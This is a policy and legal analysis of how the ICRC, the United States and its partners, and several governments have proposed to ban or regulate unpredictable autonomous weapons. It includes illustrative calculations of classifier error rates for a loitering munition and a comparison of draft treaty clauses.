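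The ICRC's public language hardened until October 2023 and softened afterwards. Its proposed rule changed much less, because the ICRC never drafted a treaty clause that banned machine learning as such. The joint appeal was written to move political leaders and the later papers to persuade lawyers, which probably explains more of the difference than a change of mind. The ICRC has consistently opposed weapons that learn their targets during use, although it first said that the ban "would include" them and later that they would "likely" be indiscriminate.

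Whether the ICRC would also ban fixed models depends on which models it considers opaque. In 2019 it told the GGE that the deep neural networks used for image recognition work in a way that is "neither predictable nor explainable". If it still holds that view, a ban on opaque machine learning would cover nearly every weapon that recognises targets by camera, and the narrower wording would ban almost as much as the joint appeal. If such networks can be sufficiently understood through thorough testing and documentation, many fixed models would be allowed. The ICRC's later texts are compatible with either answer.

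### Three weapons under the test

A gun that defends a warship against missiles is the easiest case. Air-defence systems generally use simple, rule-based software, according to the ICRC's answers of 2026. Suppose the rule is to fire at any object that approaches faster than a set speed on a course that will hit the ship. An officer can read this rule and work out what would trigger the gun, and after a strike an investigator can compare the radar track with the rule. On the open sea, the weapon satisfies all three parts of the ICRC's test. Near a coastal airport, the gun could fire at civilian aircraft if the speed is set too low, but someone with the rule and a map can see this before switching the gun to automatic mode.

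The hard case is a loitering munition with a camera and a classifier that its developers trained on pictures of enemy troop carriers and then froze. Spoljaric said in Luxembourg that, as the ICRC understood it, most loitering weapons still flew to a target that a human operator had chosen, but some armed forces and manufacturers intended to let them strike on their own.

The user can understand a good deal about the munition. In the December 2025 paper, the ICRC adds the effects of weather and enemy deception to what a user must understand. It compares this with knowing whether a guided bomb steers by satellite signals or by laser, since false signals can send a satellite-guided bomb off course and smoke can block a laser. A pilot can use that knowledge without knowing how every circuit works. The comparison suggests that a commander might understand a classifier well enough by knowing when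 it fails, even without being able to follow its calculations.

But the list of failures is much harder to complete for a classifier. The pilot knows in advance from physics that smoke scatters laser light, but a commander has no comparable theory for predicting which combination of shadow, mud and camouflage netting will cause a particular network to classify a civilian truck as a troop carrier. Testers have to find such combinations by trying them. The munition can record the image that triggered a strike and the classifier's score for it, from which investigators could see that it classified a truck as a carrier, but not necessarily why.

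Each version of the ICRC's position would therefore apply differently to this munition. The joint appeal would rule it out. The 2021 wording, which concerns effects, would allow it wherever its users could predict well enough what it would hit. The 2024 draft would be harder to satisfy, because the user would also have to explain how the munition functions in any normal or expected circumstances.

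If the munition's model keeps changing as it flies, its test record describes a version that may no longer exist. An army that launches ten of these munitions may soon have ten different weapons, because each learns from what it sees. The munitions would also need feedback on which of their identifications were correct, and a battlefield seldom provides it. A munition that treats its own guesses as correct may reinforce its mistakes.

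The ICRC holds that a state must conduct a new legal review whenever machine learning changes how a weapon selects or engages targets. If the weapon makes such changes after launch, the state cannot conduct that review during the attack. This is the strongest case for a ban, and it doesn't depend on whether anyone can interpret neural networks, since even a simple, readable model would pose the same problem if it could change its target profile after launch.

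The objection does not apply to every kind of adaptation. A weapon that adjusts its camera's exposure at dusk does not change its target profile, although testers would need to check that the adjustment does not affect what the weapon identifies. An army could also collect data from one mission, then retrain the model at base, test it, review it and freeze it again before the next mission. This would produce a new version of the fixed-classifier munition, which would raise the same questions as the original.

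### A worked example with civilian trucks

Those questions largely concern error rates, as a calculation with illustrative figures shows. Suppose the munition with the fixed classifier searches for troop carriers in an area that also has civilian trucks, and that in tests the classifier wrongly flagged 1 civilian truck in 1,000. Assume that the errors are independent, so a mistake about one truck doesn't change the chance of a mistake about another. If *p* is the chance of wrongly flagging a given civilian truck and *n* is the number of civilian trucks, the chance of at least one wrong identification is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

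With 200 trucks in the area, this comes to about 18%. If winter changes the landscape and this distribution shift raises the error rate to 1 in 50, the chance rises to about 98%.

| Error rate | Civilian trucks in the area | Chance of at least one wrong identification | Average number of wrong identifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 200 | 18% | 0.2 |
| 1 in 50 | 200 | 98% | 4 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% | 0.005 |
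| 1 in 50 | 5 | 10% | 0.1 |

A commander who knows that the rate is 1 in 50 can call off the mission, choose another weapon or require an operator to confirm each target. With only the summer test results, the commander will plan for an 18% risk when the actual risk is 98%. Commanders can take even a bad error rate into account when they judge proportionality and choose precautions, but if they don't know the rate, they may apply the law conscientiously using the wrong one.

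More testing of the same kind would not solve this. If the classifier examined about 3,000 civilian trucks without a mistake, its developers could be 95% confident that its error rate was below 1 in 1,000, but only for trucks, light and terrain like those in the test. Another 30,000 summer pictures would make the summer estimate more precise but reveal almost nothing about winter.

The ICRC offers few measurements of how much recognition deteriorates in practice. The International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement's *Towards a Movement position on autonomous weapon systems* (2022) summarises a workshop at which panellists called image-recognition algorithms "brittle" and warned that they can fail in unpredictable ways in real situations. In its December 2025 paper, the ICRC adds that the time of day, the weather and enemy countermeasures might affect a weapon's sensors and algorithms. These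 warnings are credible, but neither that paper nor the 2021 background paper gives a figure for the loss of accuracy. The rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50 is an assumption, and the true change for a given weapon could be much smaller or larger. To address this gap, the ICRC asked states in August 2026 to keep a requirement for tests in "realistic and variable operational environments".

The assumption of independent errors is also a simplification. If a tarpaulin makes a truck look like a troop carrier, the classifier may misidentify every truck with a similar tarpaulin. For a given error rate, this clustering makes it less likely that any mistake will occur but more likely that many will occur at once. A swarm can strike all of the misidentified trucks, whereas a munition with one warhead can strike only one, which is a reason to limit the number of strikes. If the munition looked at each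 of the 200 trucks ten times and every look carried an independent 1-in-1,000 risk, the chance of at least one wrong identification would rise from 18% to about 86%. This overstates the risk, because repeated looks at the same truck are not independent, but a longer flight still gives the classifier more opportunities to make a mistake.

The ICRC does not say what level of risk would be unlawful. Its December 2025 paper has a very similar example, in which someone activates a weapon against troop carriers. The ICRC calls the attack indiscriminate if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger strikes, or does not know whether objects other than enemy military vehicles might do so. A 98% chance surely meets that test, a 0.5% chance probably doesn't, and 18% is open to argument. Elsewhere in the paper, the ICRC requires users to ensure that "any and all possible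 strikes" will be lawful. No classifier with an error rate above zero could guarantee that, but neither could a pilot who relies on intelligence reports. The requirement makes more sense if it covers only foreseeable strikes, and the ICRC does limit the changes that users must consider to those they can reasonably foresee.

Reducing the number of trucks from 200 to 5, for instance by confining the munition to a short stretch of road, lowers the risk at the higher error rate from 98% to about 10%. Not knowing the error rate also becomes less dangerous, because the risk could be anywhere from 18% to 98% with 200 trucks, but only from 0.5% to 10% with 5. Because the ICRC wrote "designed or used", its 2021 wording could prohibit the munition over the town and allow it, with the same software, on the road, provided that a risk of up to 10% was acceptable given the target and the likely harm. A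 ban on machine learning as such would prohibit the munition in both places.

A limit on area or time can be relied on to keep the risk low only if someone can estimate how high the error rate might get. If smoke made the classifier wrong about half of the civilian trucks, the chance of at least one mistake with 5 trucks would be about 97%. The risk to civilian trucks is zero at every error rate only if there are none in the area, so the ICRC's proposed limit to places without civilians protects better against a poorly understood classifier than a limit on area or time. It doesn't protect enemy soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight, and they may still be there.

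## The counter-proposal from the United States and its partners

The United States and several allies share the ICRC's concern about autonomous weapons striking targets their users did not intend. They would address this risk by clarifying what existing law requires and leaving each state to test and review its own weapons, without creating new legal obligations.

The United States and its partners put their counter-proposal to the GGE in two papers. Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted *Principles and Good Practices on Emerging Technologies* (CCW/GGE.1/2022/WP.2) in 2022. In March 2023 the same six governments turned much of it into *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (CCW/GGE.1/2023/WP.4/Rev.1). UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, lists Poland as a seventh sponsor of the next revision. Czechia, Estonia, Latvia and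 Lithuania had also joined by the time the sponsors resubmitted the articles in 2025 as WP.7.

Under article 7, the draft articles neither create a legal obligation nor allow a state to depart from an existing one, although they look like a treaty. A government that endorsed them would be accepting an interpretation of law that already binds it. The 2022 paper is even looser, since states would "intend" to implement its practices "as appropriate".

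### What the draft articles prohibit

Article 1 starts from existing rules, under which nobody may use an autonomous weapon that by its nature causes unnecessary suffering, is inherently indiscriminate, or is otherwise incapable of lawful use. States must therefore not design one to target or terrorise civilians, or to carry out strikes that would invariably cause excessive civilian harm. Few governments would want such a weapon, so these bans exclude little. States must also not design a weapon to carry out strikes for which its commanders and operators would not be responsible. That ban is more substantial, but a state could satisfy it by putting a commander in charge, even if nobody could later explain why the weapon struck.

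The second paragraph of article 1 of the draft articles comes closest to the ICRC's proposed ban. It allows states to develop autonomous weapons only if their effects are "capable of being anticipated and controlled" as far as distinction (the duty to attack only military objectives) and proportionality require in the circumstances of use. This condition amounts to a ban on some unpredictable weapons.

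| | ICRC's recommendation, May 2021 | Draft articles, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Key words on effects | "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained" | "capable of being anticipated and controlled" |
| How much knowledge is enough | "Sufficiently", with no definition | As much as distinction and proportionality require |
| Stage | Design and use | Development, with separate articles on use |
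| Explanation of strikes | Part of the test | No requirement, but states should investigate incidents |
| Weapons that target people | A complete ban | No ban on targeting combatants |
| Legal force | New binding rules | No new obligation |

The sponsors' wording has one clear advantage over the ICRC's 2021 sentence, because it states what the knowledge is for. The ICRC's later papers point to the same purpose. The word "controlled" also adds a requirement beyond foresight. In Maurer's example, the user cannot switch off the weapon that strikes civilian buses, so even a user who had foreseen every strike would lack the control that the draft articles demand.

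However, the clause has no equivalent of "understood" or "explained". The navy whose opaque model reliably picks out warships on the open sea would satisfy the clause, since it can anticipate and control the effects without knowing how the model works. Article 6 partly addresses understanding by saying that states should train personnel to understand what the weapon's autonomous functions can and cannot do, and give them controls that are easy to follow.

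The clause's scope is also unclear. Article 1 gives its purpose as preventing weapons that could not comply with IHL "under any circumstances". Read literally, that would not cover a weapon built for cities if someone could use it lawfully in an empty desert. Customary law is stricter because it considers the normal or expected circumstances of a weapon's use. The second paragraph also refers to "the circumstances of their use", which would add little if one hypothetical lawful use were enough to exempt a weapon. The stricter reading therefore fits the paragraph better, but a government could find support for the looser one.

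### Testing, limits and review

To make effects foreseeable and controllable, the draft articles recommend rigorous testing, legal reviews, and consideration of safeguards. These safeguards include self-destruct or self-deactivation mechanisms for munitions, and limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of an operation. Under the articles, states should also consider ways to reduce automation bias, which is operators' tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Much of this overlaps with the limits the ICRC proposed for weapons outside its bans. However, the ICRC wants such limits to bind states, whereas the sponsors would have developers consider them.

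Further articles set rules for each attack. The weapon must perform with "adequate reliability" so that its users can direct force at military targets in the circumstances. When commanders assess proportionality, they should consider how well the weapon identifies targets, how many civilians are likely to be present, and how many real targets are in the area.

The number of real targets can matter as much as the error rate. In winter, the loitering munition's classifier wrongly flags 1 civilian truck in 50. If it recognises every troop carrier, then among 200 civilian trucks and 20 carriers it would flag about 4 trucks and all 20 carriers, so about one identification in six would be wrong. If only 2 carriers were there, the same classifier would be wrong in about two identifications out of three. "Adequate reliability" therefore cannot be a fixed property of the software, and the sponsors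 are right to tie it to the circumstances.

Article 2 adds considerations that the ICRC's test lacks. Whether a soldier may lawfully rely on autonomous functions may depend on their expected performance, the alternatives and the urgency of the situation. A unit under fire with nothing else in range could rely on a less accurate munition than a unit that had time to wait for a drone pilot could. Under the ICRC's ban, urgency would not excuse using a weapon whose effects nobody could predict.

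Under the draft articles, this reliance is judged by good faith and the information available at the time. A commander who has seen only the summer test results, and has no reason to doubt them, could comply and still strike a civilian truck in the snow. Testers are supposed to prevent this earlier by assessing performance in the anticipated circumstances. The 2022 paper also calls for reviewers to have "an appropriate understanding" of the weapon's limitations and planned uses. If the testers and reviewers all overlook winter, these steps fail. The ICRC's ban would fail too, because everyone would wrongly believe they could predict the weapon's effects.

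Article 3 also covers a weapon that keeps the enemy out of a place, such as a mountain pass, when the place is itself a military objective. The weapon must be reliable enough to keep its force within that place. Such a weapon resembles the fenced minefield, but a pass that soldiers want to block may also be a road that refugees need, so their safety depends heavily on the warnings and monitoring that article 5 lists as possible precautions.

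### The case for relying on existing law

The sponsors' legal argument starts from the International Court of Justice's opinion, recalled in the preamble to the draft articles, that the cardinal principles of IHL apply to all weapons, including future ones. The ICRC shares this premise. If unpredictability makes a weapon indiscriminate, IHL already prohibits it; otherwise, armed forces can use the weapon lawfully, and it is not obvious why a treaty should ban it, as the ICRC proposes.

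The dilemma is an argument against making the law stricter. It doesn't count against making the law clearer, which was one of the ICRC's reasons for an express ban. The United States told the UN Secretary-General that states should spell out how the rules apply to LAWS, and cited the draft articles as a way to do it. Both sides therefore want more detail than the general rules provide, but they disagree about what that detail should be and whether it should be legally binding.

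The sponsors also argue that autonomy could improve the protection of civilians. Under article 5, commanders may even need to consider an autonomous weapon as a precaution. Suppose a commander must destroy a troop carrier beside a market and has only unguided artillery and one loitering munition with an opaque classifier. A barrage might kill dozens of people. The munition has a single warhead, so it would probably do less damage even if it hit the wrong vehicle. A ban on the munition's technology would leave the commander with only the artillery.

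The ICRC answers that the fair comparison is with a weapon whose target a person has chosen. This is convincing when such a weapon is available, but enemy jamming can cut the link between a remotely piloted weapon and its operator. The precision argument is stronger against the 2023 joint appeal, which would rule out the munition altogether, than against the ICRC's 2021 sentence, which might not. The sponsors' papers contain no data on how often autonomous weapons have spared civilians.

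Their third argument is that engineers and reviewers are better placed than treaty negotiators to judge reliability, because it is a matter of degree. Every weapon fails at some rate, and a general qualifier in a treaty cannot specify how many errors are tolerable against a given target. Engineers can measure the failure rate and redesign the weapon, and reviewers can restrict its use or reject it.

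The counter-proposal is persuasive about how to make a weapon safer, but it requires a great deal of trust in the reviewers. The 2022 paper lets states decide how to conduct legal reviews and makes the exchange of experience voluntary, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. Few countries are known to conduct such reviews. National reviewers would also have to apply the ICRC's ban, but other governments could hold their state to it.

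### Directive 3000.09

The United States already has an internal system along these lines, set out in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Usually called Directive 3000.09, it replaced a 2012 version. The directive is meant to minimise failures that could lead to an "unintended engagement", but it does not ban unpredictable weapons. The term covers force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable civilian harm around an intended target.

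The department defines failure broadly enough to include software errors, enemy spoofing and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". A classifier that misreads an unfamiliar winter landscape would count as a failure even if its code ran as written. The department defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, and adds that this does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk by never attacking. The directive gives no figure for an acceptable level, but it makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

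Most new autonomous weapons need approval from two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development, and from a similar panel before fielding. The officials check, among other things, that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intends or, if it can't, will break off or get input from an operator. Testers must use realistic conditions and allow for an enemy who adapts.

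After fielding a weapon, the department must watch for changes in its surroundings that call for new tests. This requirement addresses distribution shift more directly than anything in the draft articles. A substantial change to the algorithms, targets or intended environment requires new approval, which would make it hard to approve a munition that revises its target profile in flight, unless the original approval somehow covered the revisions.

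The Department of Defense has its own version of the ICRC's demand for explanation. It requires designers to use technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit and explain, to a degree that suits the possible consequences of an error. People who can explain a technology may still be unable to explain a particular strike. The sponsors left even this requirement out of the draft articles, although the United States, which has the largest military among them, had accepted it.

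Some weapons do not need the senior review. For example, a ship's missile-defence gun is exempt if an operator supervises it and it fires only at objects. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for other weapons if there is an urgent military need, but separate requirements for testing and legal review still apply. The directive does not apply to mines.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), whose stated purpose is to speed up the military's adoption of AI while keeping it reliable and controllable. *Defining Autonomy*, by the think tank CSIS, notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth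 about the risks of a rapid revision that shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force.

The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The deadline was 3 September, and no revised text appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 version is probably still in force. The department must notify Congress of changes, according to the Congressional Research Service, but notification would not necessarily make them public.

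Written safeguards also need staff to carry them out. Congress's audit office found that the Pentagon office chosen in 2022 to oversee the responsible use of AI had filled only 3 of its 10 posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). This makes the sponsors' reliance on internal oversight less reassuring, although it does not show that the senior weapons reviews are inadequate, since other officials conduct them.

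### Other governments

Russia, India, Israel and Turkey also oppose new binding rules, but not all of them want the detailed guidance that the draft articles offer. In a 2022 paper on how international law applies to LAWS, surveyed in *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies* (Anand and Puscas, 2023), Russia argued that existing law is sufficient and does not need to be modernised. According to SIPRI, Russia, India and Cuba in particular opposed most of the draft text when the GGE tried to agree on recommendations in 2021.

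India has called a binding instrument premature, which leaves open the possibility of one later. Israel considers IHL adequate and has stressed that autonomy could make attacks more precise. Turkey has also not supported new binding rules. All three governments reportedly make or buy autonomous weapons, which gives them an interest in the outcome. That interest is a reason to examine their legal argument closely, but it does not refute the argument.

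Some members of the American-led group that sponsored the draft articles also worked with governments outside it. According to UNODA, Australia, Canada, Estonia, Poland and the United Kingdom submitted a joint working paper, WP.8, in 2025 with Denmark, Germany, Portugal, Singapore and Sweden. The United States did not join them. Denmark, Germany and Sweden also signed a paper on the "human element" that year with France and seven other European states. Germany did not sponsor the draft articles in 2023 or 2025, and its signing of WP.8 does not imply that it supports them.

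### The ICRC's reply

The ICRC does not deny that existing law applies, but the closing part of its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (2025) argues for a two-tier instrument. The ICRC is concerned that legal limits can wear away in practice. In 2026 it argued that three trends risk eroding the limits IHL already sets: the loosening of constraints on where and against what armed forces may use these weapons, the development of swarms, and the use of AI in targeting.

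This argument answers the claim that existing law suffices more directly than a dispute over definitions would. If many states accepted wider areas and less certain targets, their practice could gradually change what counts as "indiscriminate" or "feasible" in customary law. National policy is even easier to change, as the American order for a new directive within 90 days shows. A treaty would be harder to undo. But it would bind only the states that join it, and the governments most likely to loosen their practice may be the least likely to join.

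The ICRC has also cited language that states themselves agreed to when arguing that more is needed. In 2023 the GGE agreed that control is needed to uphold compliance with IHL. The ICRC told the Secretary-General that this principle should guide the drafting of a binding instrument, but did not insist that the treaty mention "human control". In August 2026 the ICRC called the GGE's draft report a sufficient basis for negotiating such an instrument, although an earlier version of that text, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), had wording on effects close to that of the draft articles. According to a United Nations transcript, Australia told the GGE that it could accept the words "predictable" and "explainable" with a qualifier such as "adequately".

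## Treaty proposals that adopted or adapted the prohibition

Of the governments that drafted treaty clauses, Chile, Mexico and Pakistan stayed closest to the ICRC's recommended ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. Others proposed banning weapons outside human control, and either included predictability in the meaning of control or left it to the rules for permitted weapons. China described a weapon so extreme that few armies would want it. The papers from Pakistan, Palestine, China, the European group and the sponsors of a draft sixth protocol do not cite the ICRC, so similar wording does not prove that it came from the ICRC.

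### The chair's elements and the Sixth Review Conference

The GGE's chair came nearest to a prohibition in his summary of April 2021, a month before the ICRC's recommendation, when he restated the rule against using weapons whose effects users cannot limit as IHL requires. This rule covers use but not development, and a weapon could satisfy it even if nobody understood how it worked. According to Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work*, he also suggested that states ensure an operator or commander exercises judgement over the circumstances of use, for instance through constraints on the weapon. The policy options he recorded included a moratorium on developing and using autonomous weapons while states negotiated a treaty.

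Opposition, mainly from Russia, India and Cuba, kept even these modest elements from becoming recommendations. The GGE had agreed on nothing of substance by the time the Sixth Review Conference met from 13 to 17 December.

The conference continued the talks, giving the group ten days in 2022 to consider proposals and work out "possible measures" by consensus. The mandate allowed the group to use the CCW's existing protocols as an example, which gave supporters of a treaty a basis to work from (CCW Group of Governmental Experts, *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts*, 2022). States submitted ten working papers that year, although Russia prevented the March session from meeting formally (Acheson, *Potential convergence confronts persistent obstinance at the GGE on autonomous weapons*, 2022).

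### Chile, Mexico and Pakistan

Chile and Mexico introduced their treaty elements on 5 August 2021, less than three months after the ICRC's announcement, and resubmitted them in 2022. Anand and Puscas report that the two governments would ban weapons whose effects nobody can limit as IHL requires and whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict "or" explain. This wording includes all the ICRC's terms, but because of the "or" it can be read as narrowly as the ICRC's 2026 text, banning a weapon only if nobody can do any of the three sufficiently.

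Chile and Mexico went further than the ICRC, which maintained that existing law already prohibits these weapons. They argued that IHL is insufficient because its drafters assumed that humans would make the necessary value judgements when applying force. On that view, a treaty would have to fill a gap as well as clarify the law.

Pakistan's *Proposal for an international legal instrument on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2023) would prohibit developing, deploying or using six kinds of autonomous weapon in all circumstances. The last is weapons whose effects "cannot be adequately predicted, understood and explained". This is the ICRC's test with the verbs reordered and "sufficiently" changed to "adequately", and it is just as vague about how much knowledge is enough.

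The ban on unpredictable effects may add little to Pakistan's list of prohibited weapons, however. The list starts with weapons that take decisions on the use of force without "human control over the decision to use force". If activating a weapon does not count as control over that decision, this item alone would ban every autonomous weapon, predictable or not. If activation does count, the ban on unpredictable effects would cover weapons that the first item does not. Pakistan does not say which it means, but its rules for permitted weapons make more sense if activation counts. They would confine weapons to targets that are military by nature and to places without civilians, and would limit the time and area of an attack. A weapon that needed a person's approval for each strike would hardly need all these limits.

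Pakistan names machine learning as a cause of unpredictability but leaves it out of the ban. Its rules for permitted weapons require that they be unable to change their targeting parameters without a human's explicit approval. A munition that revises its target profile in flight would break this rule. One whose classifier stays fixed would not, although it could still fall under the ban if its users could not adequately predict or explain its effects.

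The United States and its partners trust national reviews to settle such questions. Pakistan considers these reviews useful but insufficient, because other states cannot verify them.

### Draft Protocol VI

The governments behind the draft sixth protocol were closer to the ICRC's position at first than they were later. Costa Rica, Panama, Peru, the Philippines, Sierra Leone and Uruguay formed a group in 2021 that had grown to 13 members by the end of the year, according to SIPRI. Human Rights Watch reported that the group, when it had ten members, wanted a protocol to prohibit fully autonomous weapons, autonomous weapons that target people and those "lacking sufficient predictability". The last two categories correspond to the two bans the ICRC recommended.

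In Argentina and others' *Roadmap Towards a New Protocol on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), ten governments listed points on which they thought delegations already agreed, including the need to "prohibit or regulate" weapons that are "not sufficiently predictable or controllable to meet legal requirements". A government could accept this without banning any weapon. The ten governments also proposed prohibiting weapons designed to attack outside a responsible chain of human command, but that prohibition does not mention predictability. They probably chose weaker wording than the ICRC's to find common ground, since the Roadmap also repeats several design limits from the American-led group's paper of that year.

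Eleven governments then turned the idea into treaty language. Under article 3 of Argentina and others' *Draft Protocol VI* (2022), states could not develop, produce, possess, acquire, deploy, transfer or use an autonomous weapon if:

- its autonomous functions are designed for attacks "outside meaningful human control"; and
- its use does not comply with the principles of IHL or the dictates of public conscience.

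The proposal forbids as wide a range of acts as the ICRC's 2024 submission, but it may cover very few weapons. Read literally, the "and" between its two conditions means that a weapon must meet both to be prohibited. States could then keep a weapon that nobody controls, so long as its use complied with IHL and did not offend public conscience. The sponsors talk of keeping machines out of life-and-death decisions, which suggests that they may have intended two separate categories, but the sentence is hard to read that way because it begins with "if" and joins its conditions with "and".

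Argentina and others define meaningful human control as enough human judgement and intervention to preserve responsibility, and an operator's ability to supervise the weapon and to deactivate it or abort its operation. They do not use the words "understood", "predicted" or "explained", although an operator could hardly supervise a weapon well without some understanding of it. They mention "self-learning" only in the article on legal reviews, which would require a new review when learning changes a weapon's effects or use. That requirement would not help with a munition that changes during an attack, when no review is possible.

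The draft also dropped the separate ban on targeting people. Evan Garcia, the Philippine ambassador, presented it as a stand against "reducing humans to mere data sets", according to the Philippine Mission to the UN in Geneva. But article 3 would allow a sentry gun that selects people by sensor data if it met the general conditions. The provision closest to Garcia's point is a rule against data sets that amplify social biases, such as those of race and gender.

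The eleven sponsors submitted another paper in 2023, this time with Colombia, Palestine and Peru, according to UNODA.

### Meaningful human control

"Meaningful human control" had been part of the CCW talks since 2013, and the advocacy groups preferred it to "unpredictable". In *Convention on Conventional Weapons runs out of road as states adopt* (2023), Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, read the Austrian, Palestinian and Pakistani papers of March 2023 as calls to ban weapons that nobody can use with such control. It paired this ban with one on weapons that target humans. Article 36, a member of the coalition, had welcomed the ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons in 2021 because it fitted the group's own scheme, so the group evidently thought the two terms addressed much the same concern.

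The labels "uncontrolled" and "unpredictable" overlap because a person who cannot foresee what a weapon will strike has little control over it, but bans on the two need not cover the same weapons. For example, a navy might launch a munition that cannot be recalled into a stretch of sea containing only enemy warships. Its effects are predictable enough for the ICRC's 2021 wording, but it fails the definition of control in Draft Protocol VI because its operator cannot abort the attack. The munition with the opaque classifier would satisfy that definition more easily if it had a video link and an operator with a stop button. However, the operator may still lack the ability, required by the ICRC's 2024 wording, to predict or explain how the munition identifies targets.

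How much the label matters therefore depends on what a treaty requires for control. The State of Palestine (2023) described these requirements most fully. It proposed prohibiting the development and use of autonomous weapons that target people directly or that cannot be used with meaningful human control. For a user to have such control, a weapon must be "sufficiently predictable, reliable, understandable and explainable, and traceable".

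Palestine defines a weapon as predictable if users can reasonably anticipate how it will function. It is understandable and explainable if they know beforehand what will trigger it and can say afterwards why it struck a particular person or object. Reliability means consistent, safe and secure performance, and traceability means that investigators can attribute a wrongful outcome to individual people. A weapon must meet every requirement, so this ban includes the ICRC's entire test and is stricter. For example, it would prohibit a munition that its users understood perfectly if an enemy could easily hack it.

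Palestine also goes furthest of these governments on machine learning. In its rules for developers, it writes that "AI / machine learning-based data processing shall be avoided", because such methods may be too complex and unpredictable for a user to know their limits. This wording is weaker than a prohibition and appears in the part on regulation, but in practice it would rule out almost any munition with a trained classifier, including one frozen before use. The 2023 joint appeal by Spoljaric and Guterres went about as far seven months later.

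Under Palestine's proposal, a weapon still counts as autonomous if its operator clicks to accept each target without considering what it is. The proposal calls such a click a "nominal human input". Without this rule, an army could escape a ban based on human control by adding a button to a sentry gun. It is hard to prove that an input was nominal, since a log records the click but not whether the operator considered the target.

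Palestine's proposal would ban weapons that "cannot be used" with control, a narrower class than the weapons "designed or used" in an unpredictable way that the ICRC would ban. A radar-hunting munition can be adequately controlled over open sea, so Palestine's ban does not obviously apply when a commander sends the same munition over a busy port. Palestine would cover that use through its regulations, which would keep autonomous weapons out of towns and other places where civilians are present, while the ICRC's wording covers it in the ban itself.

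Austria's *Revised working paper* (2023) treats unpredictability as a consequence of lost control. A weapon that fails the paper's conditions for control risks having effects that nobody can adequately explain or predict. Moyes and Sohrabi, writing for Article 36, singled out the Austrian and Palestinian papers among those submitted that March in *Constructive conversations in the CCW provide a foundation for productive work elsewhere* (2023). As the title suggests, they expected the discussions to be most useful outside the CCW.

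### The European two-tier paper

France and Germany suggested in September 2021 that states prohibit weapons operating outside a responsible human chain of command. With five other countries, they developed the idea in Finland and others' *Working paper* (2022), which the GGE's list of documents also attributes to Italy. Its sponsors wanted states to commit not to develop, produce, acquire, deploy or use fully autonomous lethal weapons "completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command".

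The word "completely" makes this ban much narrower than the ICRC's, because almost no weapon an army would buy is completely outside human control. A commander who activates a loitering munition, sets its search area and is responsible for the result has some control over it, even if nobody can predict what its classifier will identify as a target.

The ICRC's three verbs, "understand", "predict" and "explain", reappear in the conditions for all other autonomous weapons. Developers, commanders and operators must understand, as far as their role requires, how the weapon works, what effects it has and how it is likely to interact with its surroundings. This understanding should enable commanders and operators to predict the weapon's behaviour beforehand and explain it afterwards. The passage is clearer than the ICRC's 2021 sentence because it includes developers and specifies when prediction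 and explanation are needed.

Moving the verbs out of the ban matters less than it seems, because Finland and others would have states commit to develop and use these weapons "only" when the conditions are fulfilled. That would also commit states not to build a weapon people don't understand, so an opaque munition could be off limits even though it falls outside the ban.

Conditions are easier to interpret loosely than a prohibition. The sponsors qualify some of theirs, such as the ability to deactivate a weapon, with "unless technically not feasible", and they describe the remaining work as putting the commitment into practice at national level. They do not mention machine learning or specify whether the commitments would be legally binding. A state that judged its own munition to be well enough understood could claim to have complied, and other states would have little basis for objecting.

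### China's "unacceptable" weapons

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) also divides weapons into those to ban and those to regulate. It lists five basic characteristics of an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon:

- it carries a lethal payload
- humans neither intervene in its task nor control it at any stage
- nobody can stop it once it has started
- it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets
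- it learns from its environment and expands its capabilities "in a degree exceeding human expectations"

The last of these overlaps with the ICRC's test, because a weapon that learns to do things nobody expected has effects nobody could predict. China's description, which does not use the term "machine learning", covers a munition that rewrites its target profile in flight. It does not cover a munition whose fixed classifier makes an unexpected mistake in snow, because that munition has learned nothing new.

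China would also apply a ban to far fewer weapons. It suggests a legal instrument against weapons that have all five characteristics, and Acheson also understood the proposal to require all five. The self-learning munition would not be banned if it had an off switch or attacked only vehicles. A weapon that kills regardless of target is already indiscriminate under IHL, so the proposal would prohibit hardly anything that armed forces could lawfully use today. China says the list is not exhaustive, but adding characteristics would narrow the ban further if a weapon must have all of them.

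Some weapons fall between China's two categories. An "acceptable" weapon must always be under human control, and humans must be able to suspend it at any time. A munition that nobody can recall but that attacks only radars is not "acceptable", yet it lacks the characteristics that would make it "unacceptable". China does not say what should happen to such a weapon.

China proposes to model the ban on the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers, which prohibits the use and transfer of those weapons but not their development. China may have been thinking more of the protocol's preventive character than of its exact terms. The five characteristics cannot come from the ICRC's 2021 recommendation, because China had put them forward in 2018, as *China's position on autonomous weapons* recounts.

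China and the European group confine their bans to "lethal" weapons. Article 36 (2023) criticised the American-led group for using the same word, on the grounds that death is a possible outcome of using a weapon, not a characteristic of the weapon. The objection is sound, because a munition built to destroy unmanned radar equipment can still kill a technician standing nearby, and its intended target does not make its effects easier to predict.

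### The clauses side by side

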